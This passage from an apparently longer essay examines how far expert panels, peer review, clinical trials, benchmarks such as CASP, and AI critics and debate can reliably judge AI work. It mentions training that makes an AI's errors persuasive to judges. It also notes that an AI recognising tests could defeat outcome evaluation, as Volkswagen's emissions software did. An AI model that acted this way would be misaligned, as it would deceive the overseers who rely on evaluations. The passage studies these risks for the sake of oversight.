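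where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. With three members who are each right 70% of the time, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. If p is above one half, adding members pushes this probability towards 100%. If p is below one half, adding members pushes it towards zero.

| Members | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 40% of the time | Each right 70% of the time, with shared errors |
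|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 76% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% | 86% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% | 91% |

The last column shows what happens when the members' errors are not fully independent. Suppose that on 30% of questions the members are either all right or all wrong, perhaps because they learned the same mistaken rule or because the work contains a detail that would fool any of them. On those questions the panel is right 70% of the time, the same as one person. On the other 70% of questions, a panel of eleven is right 92.2% of the time. Overall, the panel is right 0.7 × 0.922 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.855 of the time, or about 86%. Extra members help only on the questions where people err independently, so even a very large panel can't be right more than 0.7 + 0.21 = 0.91 of the time, or 91%.

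The column for members who are usually wrong applies when training has made an AI's errors persuasive. In one of Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiments, individual judges rejected 59% of wrong answers before such training and 35% after it. If eleven such judges voted independently and every wrong answer were equally hard to spot, the majority would reject 73% of wrong answers before the training but only 15% after it, because the judges who spotted an error would then usually be outvoted.

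### When two committees judge the same papers

The best evidence on whole panels comes from the 2014 NeurIPS conference. Its program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees, each with at least three reviewers per paper. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the results. The committees made different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. One accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were on both lists.

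Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe a larger repeat of the experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. In 2021, two committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of 882 papers (23.0%). Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1%. Again, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

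This experiment also makes Jan Leike's figure of 94% agreement on which papers deserved a talk less impressive. One committee picked 29 papers for talks or short "spotlight" presentations and the other picked 25, but they agreed on only three of these papers. Nearly all of the agreement was on papers that neither committee picked. The committees disagreed about talks and spotlights only 8% less often than they would have by picking at random.

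Much of the inconsistency comes from differences of opinion. After correcting for generous and harsh reviewers, Cortes and Lawrence attribute half of the variation in scores to views that a paper's other reviewers don't share. They don't think conferences should try to remove all of the inconsistency. Two committees that judged papers by the length of their reference lists would agree perfectly and still choose badly. Cortes and Lawrence would rather committees' mistakes varied, so that the same kind of paper isn't rejected every time.

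Discussion hardly brought the two committees at NeurIPS in 2021 any closer to agreement, even though it let members share what they knew. The correlation between the committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it. On 24 papers, the committees reached opposite decisions, each unanimously.

Discussion brings people on the same committee closer to agreement. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) studied ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. In 2025, the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after authors had replied and reviewers had talked. They then simulated similar score changes without giving the reviewers any new information. Agreement rose, but the share of chosen papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. The simulation shows that more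 agreement is weak evidence of better judgment. It doesn't prove that discussion is harmful, because real replies can correct a reviewer's mistake.

Their data also suggest what happens to a lone critic, such as the pharmacologist. About three in ten of the papers that authors did not withdraw had one score well below the rest. In half of these cases the low reviewer later raised the score, and committees accepted 53% of those papers. When the reviewer did not raise it, committees accepted 19%. Some of the reviewers who raised their scores had surely been wrong at first, but nobody can tell from the scores how many.

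Adding more reviewers of the same kind takes a lot of work for a small improvement. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that raising the number of reviews per paper at ICLR 2027 from about 3.1 to 3.9 would take some 50 extra working years and increase the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance from 58.5% to 60.8%. They define a paper's quality as what its reviewers' opinions have in common, so their estimates don't account for mistakes that all reviewers share.

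Conference review may be getting less reliable in the first round. Arbuzov and colleagues find that first-round scores distinguished less well between papers each year from 2023 to 2027, but they see no trend in final scores. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used final scores from ICLR to estimate how often a second committee would reach a different decision. The estimates were 20% to 25% for 2017 to 2025, also with no robust trend.

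### How often experts agree about AI work

Conference reviewers are volunteers with many papers to read, so paid experts with more time might do better. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI gathered 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a legal document or a slide deck, from 44 occupations. For 220 of these tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared an AI's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

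The researchers counted a win for the AI as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. They measured agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Agreement averaged 70.8%, compared with the 50% expected if graders picked winners by tossing a coin. An automated grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time.

Experts agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. Some of the disagreement about stronger models is harmless, because it doesn't matter which of two equally good pieces of work a grader prefers. But experts will also disagree if one piece has a serious fault that only some of them notice, and we can't tell these cases apart from the agreement rate alone. The models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are well behind today's, so experts comparing current AI work with a professional's may agree even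 less.

Experts agree more readily on narrow questions than on overall merit. In Kim and colleagues' study, pairs of scientists agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism of a paper was correct, but only 59.9% of the time on how significant it was. The comparison is rough because they had two options for correctness and three for significance. Most of the criticisms were correct, so raters would often have agreed on correctness by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement on correctness was 0.28 by Cohen's kappa and 0.82 by Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement. AC1 is less distorted when most ratings fall in one category.

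Other recent studies show a similar pattern:

- In *EduIllustrate* (2026), 20 experts rated AI-made explanations for students. They agreed strongly on whether the explanations were logically coherent and less on whether they would teach well.
- In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts appraised research on microbes and cancer. They disagreed completely on 7.7% of multiple-choice items and 19.8% of items that asked for a rating.
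- In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts rated the overall quality of analyses by two versions of an AI system. The experts' scores differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39 points that separated the two versions.
- In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three trained graders marked AI answers to business cases using criteria they had each written. Their scores for one case ranged from 0% to 100%.

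An overseer can therefore learn more from a panel by asking whether a calculation is right or a source exists than by asking for a score out of ten. Somebody still has to decide how much each answer matters, and experts disagree about that too.

### Judging what has not happened yet

Many decisions about an AI's work depend on a forecast. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts gave probabilities for outcomes such as whether a government would stay in power. On average they did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules that extrapolated from the past. Specialists were hardly more accurate than experts forecasting outside their own field. Experts who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily did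 better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

Tetlock later found that well-run groups can do much better. In a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency funded from 2011 to 2015, he, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues recruited thousands of volunteers. They identified the best by their records, put them in teams and gave better forecasters more weight in the average forecast. They also pushed that average closer to 0% or 100%, which makes sense when forecasters hold different evidence. If five people with separate reasons each put the chance of an event at 70%, their combined reasons probably support a higher figure.

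Most questions in the tournament had an answer within about a year, so forecasters soon learned how they had done. Kahneman and Klein think people need prompt feedback like this to develop sound intuitions. A panel judging what effects a new technology will have over the next 30 years gets no such feedback, and nobody can pick its members by their record on similar questions.

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* directly tests whether experts can judge research ideas in advance. Si and colleagues had researchers carry out ideas from a language model and from humans. As proposals, the model's ideas had averaged 5.4 out of 10 for overall quality, against 4.6 for the human ideas. As finished projects, the model's ideas fell further, to 3.4, against 4.0 for the human ideas, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A panel choosing by the proposals' average scores would have preferred the model's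 ideas but would not have ended up with better projects.

Reviewers also did badly at picking out the better ideas within each group. The correlation between an idea's overall score and the finished project's score was −0.09 for the model's 24 ideas and 0.16 for the 19 human ones. These figures are very imprecise because the samples are so small, and reviewers' errors in scoring the finished projects also lower any correlation. The first reviewers may have had some modest ability to predict results, but the experiment gives no sign of a strong one.

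Their comments help explain why. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that a method would work and judged how exciting it would be if it did. Reviewers of the finished projects could see when a method hadn't beaten simpler ones or had used too much computing power. The first reviewers could have found some faults, such as one of the model's ideas relying on a dataset that does not exist, but only an experiment could show whether a method worked. The ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, so the study is poor evidence about how good AI ideas are now, but experimental results are still hard to predict.

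### Choosing which experts to believe

All panels depend on somebody choosing the members, and often on somebody deciding between them when they disagree. An overseer who could assess the experts' reasoning directly would have less need of a panel. The philosopher Alvin Goldman described this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between two rival experts:

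- the arguments they give, and how well they answer each other;
- how many other experts agree with each of them;
- what people who assess experts think of them, including their qualifications;
- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

Laypeople often can't follow experts' arguments, because these depend on facts only specialists know. Goldman suggests that laypeople can still notice which expert has an answer to every objection. But this test might favor a quick debater over an expert who is right.

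Agreement among more experts is stronger evidence only if they reach their views at least partly independently. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond his word, however many followers he has. Suppose an expert is three times as likely to approve a design if it is safe as if it is not. Her approval then triples the odds that it is safe. Approval from a second, equally good expert who judges independently would triple the odds again, to nine times their original level. If he copies her, they stay at three times that level. An overseer should therefore collect written verdicts before the panel meets and ask how each member reached theirs.

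Qualifications may help an overseer tell an expert from an impostor, but they are less useful for choosing among experts. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 experienced reviewers with editors' ratings of 2,856 of their reviews. According to the guide *Peer Review*, no identifiable type of formal training or experience predicted who reviewed well, and the researchers advise journals to rate reviews routinely instead.

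Track records are the most promising of Goldman's five sources of evidence, because a layperson can sometimes check a prediction without understanding how the expert made it. For example, anybody can check an eclipse prediction by looking up at the predicted time, even though few people could calculate that time themselves. When outcomes take too long, an overseer can build a track record from tests with planted errors, like those Leike recommends. But an expert who is good at finding coding mistakes may be no better than others at judging whether a project is worthwhile.

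### What a panel can judge in advance

To check how well the 2014 reviewers had judged papers, Cortes and Lawrence counted the papers' citations seven years later. Among accepted papers, the correlation between quality scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is no better than chance. Among the rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that the process identified poor papers well but was bad at identifying good ones.

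The evidence supports only a weaker version of that conclusion. A correlation of 0.22 is low, though accepted papers had all scored fairly well, and a narrower range of scores tends to lower the correlation. Citations also measure influence rather than correctness. One rejected paper later received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation of ICLR 2027, the median rejected paper was well below the median accepted one in quality, but 22% of accepted papers came from the bottom half of submissions.

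If an AI can easily produce more work, an overseer can accept a panel that rejects many good proposals, as Leike argued, but not one that lets this much weak work through. For high-stakes work, the panel needs narrower questions and members who look for faults separately before they talk. Specialists can then settle many questions that a layperson can't, because at least one of them already knows what the fault looks like. For example, they can tell whether a trial assigned its patients fairly, whether a contract omits a standard protection, or whether a bridge design allows for the wind.

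A panel is much less reliable when nobody has that knowledge. It can't reliably predict whether an untested method will work, which of several good proposals will matter most, or what a policy will do over decades. Its members can also all miss a fault if their whole field shares a mistaken assumption, a particular worry in a young field such as AI alignment. Even when the knowledge exists, applying it may take too long, as with a mathematical proof that referees need years to check. When an idea's value depends on an experiment, the panel can still judge whether the experiment is safe and worth running.

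## What can institutions settle over years that no person can?

A trial with thousands of patients can show whether a new drug saves lives, a question that a panel of cardiologists could otherwise only debate. Such trials are a form of judgment by institutions, which much of modern science depends on.

### Results that no one person could check

In the early 1980s, 99 physicists published a measurement of how often high-energy light produces "charmed" particles, which exist for a tiny fraction of a second. According to *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985), preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. Five groups then searched about 2.5 million photographs and found 47 of the events they were looking for. No university could have done this alone, and many of the physicists would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given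 number in the paper.

Hardwig calls this reliance on other people's evidence epistemic dependence. Suppose Ana knows that the detector worked, Ben knows what it recorded, and Carla knows that if Ana and Ben are right, the particles live for a certain time. Carla has tested neither the detector nor the recordings. Hardwig thinks we must say either that Carla knows the particles' lifetime without having all the evidence herself, or that the group knows it although no member does.

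A community can have good grounds for accepting work that no member could check alone. But Hardwig argues that every chain of trust must end with somebody who has the evidence. If a hundred people accept an AI's analysis because each assumes that one of the others tested it, their agreement is no evidence that the analysis is correct.

A community can also keep testing ideas that most of its members think are wrong. In the 1920s and 1930s, geologists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could move the continents, but a few, such as Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) argues that this was good for geology even if du Toit was unreasonable to do it.

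Kitcher supports this with a model of chemists looking for the structure of a molecule. If n of them use a method, it succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its chance of success with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly adding people brings the probability close to p. Suppose there are 50 chemists, k is 0.1, and p is 50% for X-ray images and 30% for building models by guesswork. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods never both succeed. If all 50 chemists choose the better method, they have about a 50% chance of finding the structure. If 28 use X-rays and 22 build models, the chance is 74%.

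If every chemist chose the most promising method, they would all use X-rays. Competing for a prize would lead to a better result, because some would switch to a less crowded method to improve their own chance of winning. In this example, they would stop switching with 33 on X-rays and 17 on models, which gives a 73% chance of success.

The numbers depend on generous assumptions. Michael Weisberg notes on his project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, that he and Ryan Muldoon have criticised the model, partly because real scientists don't know what everyone else is working on or how likely each method is to succeed. Kitcher also assumes that everybody will recognise the right answer when somebody finds it. If they didn't, dividing the work would only produce more answers to argue about.

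### How a trial detects what a doctor cannot

Institutions often recognise the right answer through evaluation by outcome, which is hindsight evaluation with enough repetition to separate a real effect from luck.

Suppose that 10% of patients with a heart condition die within a year, and that a new drug would reduce this to 8%. A doctor who treated 100 patients with the old drug and 100 with the new one would expect ten deaths in the first group and eight in the second. But about a quarter of the time, more patients would die on the better drug by chance, so even a very skilled doctor couldn't reliably tell from these patients which drug was better.

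Researchers can calculate how many patients each arm of a trial needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the chance of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For death rates of 10% and 8%, the trial needs about 3,200 patients per arm. The researchers then expect 320 deaths on the old drug and 256 on the new one, a gap of 64. Chance typically moves this gap by about 23 in either direction, and they treat a gap of more than 45 as real. To detect a fall from 10% to 9%, they would need about 13,500 patients per arm.

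Even a trial this large can give the wrong result. It gives a false alarm for 5% of useless drugs, and half of those false alarms favour the drug, so 2.5% of useless drugs pass. This matters more when researchers test many useless drugs.

| Drugs tested | Drugs that work | Trials each must pass | Working drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass | Useless share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
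| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 80 | 23 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2 | 64 | 1 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 80 | 248 | 76% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2 | 64 | 6 | 9% |

A second trial rejects nearly all the useless drugs that passed the first by luck, but also rejects some good ones. It doesn't help if both trials share a flaw, such as measuring the wrong thing.

Even large trials can miss rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in a fraction r of patients, the chance of seeing no cases among 3,000 is (1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when r is about 1 in 1,000, so a trial of 3,000 patients with no cases rules out only higher rates. A trial of that size would miss a harm affecting 1 in 10,000 patients 74% of the time, yet that harm would injure about 100 people if a million took the drug. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports after they approve a drug.

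Harms that resemble common illnesses are even harder to notice, because a doctor whose patient has a heart attack has no particular reason to blame a painkiller. Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib, as Vioxx, in 1999. In a later trial of about 2,600 people, Bresalier and colleagues (2005) found that 46 people on the drug had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 on a placebo. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in 2004, after millions of people had taken it.

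### Accepting treatments that nobody understands

Outcomes can justify using something even when no one knows how it works. Alex John London, an ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has long relied on this kind of justification. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies the mood of people with bipolar disorder. London thinks that people who insist on an explanation from every medical AI are asking more of it than they ask of drugs. He would rather see careful tests of how accurate a system is at a specific task.

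Some convincing medical explanations have also turned out to be wrong. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these were a warning sign of sudden death. Echt and colleagues (1991) tested two of these drugs against a placebo and found that 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. A panel of specialists could have approved this treatment for years without noticing that it killed people.

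The main objection to London is that without an explanation, nobody knows when a system will stop working. Caruana and colleagues (2015) describe a model that learned from hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. They had died less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma.

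The researchers found this fault by inspecting a readable version of the model. Testing its predictions against more records from the same hospitals would have missed it. A trial in which the model made the decisions could also have exposed the fault, but only by putting patients at risk. Outcome tests are most convincing when they test the decision people will actually make, on the kind of cases they will meet. An explanation helps people guess which cases will differ from the ones tested.

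### Two AI systems and their answer keys

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and for decades researchers struggled to predict the shape from the chain. Since 1994, a competition called CASP has tested their methods every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have just measured or will soon measure, but have not published. Competitors receive only the chains and submit their predictions before the shapes become public. Assessors then compare the predictions with the measurements without knowing who made each prediction.

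The main score averages the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within one, two, four and eight ångströms of their measured positions. An ångström is roughly the width of an atom. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 overall and 87 on the hardest group of proteins. John Moult, a founder of CASP, regards a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

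No biologist could have confirmed these predictions by looking at them, and nobody needed to understand how AlphaFold made them. The evidence was especially strong because AlphaFold could not have learned the answers in advance or influenced the measurements. But this evidence covers only the kinds of prediction that CASP tests. When Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data, many matched very closely, but some that AlphaFold had rated very reliable were wrong in places. They advise treating the predictions as hypotheses to test.

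Microsoft's MAI-DxO, an AI system for diagnosing patients, has had a similar but weaker test. One language model plays five doctors with different jobs, such as choosing tests or looking for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The system starts with limited information and requests more. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, it worked through 304 difficult cases that *The New England Journal of Medicine* had published with their diagnoses. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system identified the right illness in 83% of them. Physicians were right in 36% with reference materials and 22% without. On a set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

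DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a patient who kept falling, bruised easily and was losing teeth. The language model GPT-5, used alone, suggested nerve problems and ordered a string of tests without finding the cause. MAI-DxO suggested scurvy because the patient had had stomach surgery and rarely ate fruit, and the vitamin C test it ordered confirmed the diagnosis. Although few doctors would think of scurvy today, any doctor can check for it with a blood test.

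Physicians who miss most of the diagnoses would be poor judges of the AI's answers if they had only their own opinions to rely on. The confirmed diagnoses made it possible to score both the physicians and the AI, and to see how much a fair comparison matters. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) had reported that an earlier version of the AI was more than four times as accurate as physicians working without books or colleagues. With references, physicians in the new study narrowed the gap to a little over twofold.

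The new study shows that MAI-DxO is far better than individual physicians at solving written cases. The study did not include specialist teams, and it used only published cases that someone had eventually diagnosed. It involved no patients, so it could not measure whether they recovered. Microsoft plans a study with patients at a Boston hospital, where researchers will compare the system's assessments with physicians', but it has not given a start date.

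### How well science corrects itself

An institution's verdict can be no more reliable than the tests behind it, and much published research has never been independently tested. The best recent evidence on what happens when research is tested this way comes from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

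*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports SCORE's attempts to repeat 274 findings from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Most of the new studies were large enough to detect an effect of the original size almost every time. About 49% of the papers replicated, meaning that the new study found a statistically significant result in the same direction. In nearly 10%, it found a significant result that contradicted the original. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the new ones, so the typical factor explained about 1% of the variation between people instead of 6%.

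The 49% figure depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 measures, and the results ranged from 29% to 75%. A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false, because the people or circumstances may have changed in ways that matter. Still, earlier projects found similar problems. The Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 psychology studies and got significant results in 36%, compared with 97% of the originals.

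SCORE also checked whether researchers who ran the same analysis on the same data got the same numbers. According to the Center for Open Science, they could precisely reproduce about half of the claims. The study's summary, *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, emphasises a strong relationship between reproducibility and transparency.

Sometimes researchers can't begin to repeat a study. Errington and colleagues (2021) planned to redo 193 experiments from 53 influential papers on cancer biology but completed only 50, from 23 papers. None of the 193 was described in enough detail in its published paper to be repeated without asking the original scientists for more.

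In *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* (2012), the medical researcher John Ioannidis argued that errors can survive indefinitely. If nobody repeats a study, a false finding remains what he called an unchallenged fallacy. If the people who repeat it share the original team's biases, they may confirm the error and make it a perpetuated fallacy. He thought these two kinds of error might make up most of the circulating evidence in some fields, including many areas of psychology. Researchers have little incentive to look for them, since journals and employers reward new discoveries. Makel, Plucker and Hegarty (2012) estimated that only about 1% of psychology papers since 1900 were replications.

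Ioannidis was guessing about the share of false findings, but SCORE's results make his worry look reasonable. They also show that scientists can find errors in the literature when somebody funds the work. A paper that has passed peer review has met a much lower standard than a finding that several independent groups have repeated, so an overseer who relies on "published research" to judge an AI's claims should know which standard the research has met.

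When somebody discovers a serious fault, the correction can still take years. Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013) studied 2,047 retracted papers in medicine and biology and found an average of 33 months between publication and retraction. The average was 24 months for papers published after 2002 and 50 months for older ones. The newer papers' average is lower partly because their slow retractions had not happened yet when the study was done.

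How quickly a flawed paper is retracted depends heavily on how many people are examining it. In May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of hydroxychloroquine, a proposed treatment for COVID-19, based on hospital records that outsiders could not inspect. Scientists around the world read it closely, and three of its authors retracted it within two weeks. The same journal took 12 years to retract Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking a childhood vaccine to autism. By then the paper had frightened many parents out of vaccinating their children.

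### When outcomes can settle a question

Institutions can judge AI work that no person could judge, provided that five conditions hold:

- people can repeat the test often enough to separate skill from luck;
- they can measure the outcome they care about;
- the errors they make along the way are recoverable;
- those who run the tests report the results honestly, including the failures;
- the results arrive in time to be useful.

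CASP meets all five conditions. The competition repeats every two years, laboratories can measure a protein's shape, a wrong prediction hurts nobody, and competitors can't hide a bad score. Drug trials meet the conditions less fully, and much medical regulation exists to compensate. For example, regulators require many trials to be registered before they start, because a company could otherwise publish only its successful ones.

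Test results can mislead because of the thing being tested as well as the people testing it. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. US regulators missed this in laboratory tests for years, until university researchers measured the exhaust of cars on the road. An AI that could recognise a test could defeat outcome evaluation in the same way, and training an AI to produce good measured outcomes may give it a reason to do so.

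Some errors are easy to discover but impossible to undo. In 1935, the sugar industry's scientists in Queensland released cane toads to eat the beetles that were damaging the cane. The toads did little to control the beetles. They spread across northern Australia and poisoned native animals that tried to eat them. It is now clear that the release was a mistake, but Australians can't get rid of the toads. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, can't recall the copies either.

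Medical researchers reduce this risk by starting small. In London in 2006, six volunteers took an experimental drug called TGN1412, which had seemed safe in monkeys at far higher doses. Within hours all six were critically ill, though they survived. The researchers had harmed six people instead of thousands, and if they had waited a day between volunteers, they might have harmed only one. Overseers can introduce an AI system gradually too. This protects them if a small trial resembles full use, but some dangers appear only at full scale, such as the effect on a market when most traders rely on the same AI.

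Institutions can't repeat a one-off decision to test whether it was right. In 2008, governments rescued large banks to prevent an economic collapse, and economists still disagree about which rescues were necessary, because nobody can rerun 2008 without them. If an AI advised a government during a crisis like that and the economy recovered, the recovery would be weak evidence that the advice was good. People can test the same AI on many smaller decisions and hope that it does as well on the large ones. This is reasonable, as it is with a human adviser, but the decisions with the highest stakes are often the least like the ones used to test it.

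Institutions also need time, and harder questions take them longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after a proof's publication before considering it for one of its million-dollar prizes. SCORE started in 2019 and reported in 2026 on papers that were then 8 to 17 years old. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a three-year trial will produce results about a system that hardly anyone still uses. Doctors could keep using the tested version, but they would miss three years of improvements.

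A large volume of AI output makes all of this worse, even if the AI finds as many good ideas as people did. In the table of drug trials, 100 drugs work whether there are 1,000 candidates or 10,000. With 10,000 candidates, useless drugs make up 76% of those that pass one trial, up from 22% with 1,000. Testing every candidate once would take 64 million patients instead of 6.4 million. Researchers would have to choose which candidates to test by judging them in advance, which brings back the weaknesses of expert panels.

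Open-source programmers have already faced this problem on a small scale. In July 2025, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, wrote that about a fifth of that year's security reports to the project looked like worthless AI output. Only about 5% of all the reports described a real vulnerability. Three or four people worked on each report, sometimes for hours, and most were volunteers with only a few hours a week to spare.

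## How far does help from other AI systems extend human judgment?

AI systems can produce more work than people have time to check, but they can also help check it. Under the assisted standard, a person still decides whether to accept the work, and AI helps them find problems in it. Researchers have proposed three main kinds of help: a critic that points out flaws, a debate between two AIs, and a way of splitting a hard question into parts that a person can judge.

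### A critic that points to flaws

Suppose an AI writes a large program, and a person reading it would miss many of the bugs. Leike suggests giving the program to a second AI, which looks for bugs and identifies the faulty line and an input that makes the program fail. The person can then try that input. Christiano had argued that security flaws are usually easy to confirm once somebody points them out.

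A person can benefit from an AI critic without trusting it. If the critic reports a bug that isn't there, the person loses some time checking. But if it reports nothing, it may have missed a bug, so a critic helps people reject bad work more than it helps them establish that work is good.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to criticise summaries of texts and showed its critiques to people who were looking for flaws in the summaries. These people found more flaws than people without critiques, including in summaries that a human writer had deliberately made misleading. The researchers also found signs that large models could detect flaws that they could not, or did not, describe in a critique.

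McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's CriticGPT to critique code, using examples in which contractors had inserted bugs into ChatGPT's programs and described them. On bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, evaluators preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone, and caught about as many real bugs.

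### A debate before a human judge

A critic can mislead a person who can't tell whether a criticism is fair. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei therefore let an opposing AI reply to the critic. Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and that AI wins the debate.

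"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each debater picks the point most likely to defeat the other's last statement, so the debate follows a single line of argument and the judge never hears about the beaches or hotel prices. The debate ends when neither debater expects to change the judge's mind.

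Training would reward the AIs for winning the debate. Irving and colleagues hope this would make the AIs honest, because they expect lying to be harder than refuting a lie. They present this as a claim to test, and it may be true for some questions and judges but not others.

### How a short debate can settle a huge question

In theory, a judge with very modest abilities can settle extremely hard questions through debate. In one simple game, for example, two players take turns adding 1, 2 or 3 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The game can go in 223,317 different ways, but a judge who watches just one game between debaters who both play perfectly can tell whether the player who goes first can always win.

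Alice says that the first player can always win, so she goes first. Bob disagrees and goes second. Alice adds 1, Bob adds 3 to make 4, and Alice adds 1 to make 5. Whatever Bob does after that, Alice can bring the total to 9, 13, 17 and finally 21. If the target were 20, Alice's claim would be false, and Bob could beat her by bringing the total to 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. In both cases the judge only has to add small numbers and see who wins.

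Alice is claiming that she has a move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has another move such that, whatever he replies to that, and so on, she wins. Mathematicians write this as

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

where q is the question, the x's are the moves, ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", and H is the judge's quick check at the end. A problem in NP has only the first ∃, because someone offers a certificate and the judge checks it. Each further move allows for harder problems, or so most computer scientists believe.

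If the number of moves can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debate covers all of a class called PSPACE. These are the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than such a power, however long it takes. A computer can work out who wins a game like Alice and Bob's within this memory limit by exploring one line of play at a time and reusing the memory. Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE there is a fast judge who will reach the right answer if both debaters play perfectly. Their short proof uses an established theorem that every PSPACE problem can take the form of such a game. Most specialists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved that it is larger at all.

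A judge can also use debate to check answers that have no obvious short proof. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and Bob thinks she is wrong. She must then say how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. They repeat the process on that half. After about 30 rounds, only one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

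The theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes in the final check. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and list several ways real judges could fall short. People may refuse to give up a false belief, or lose track of a long debate even if they could follow each step separately. Some conclusions also depend on many pieces of weak evidence, whereas a debate examines one. Irving and colleagues' experiment used a simple image classifier as the judge instead of a person. Two AIs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing a few of its pixels to the classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

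### Splitting a question into parts

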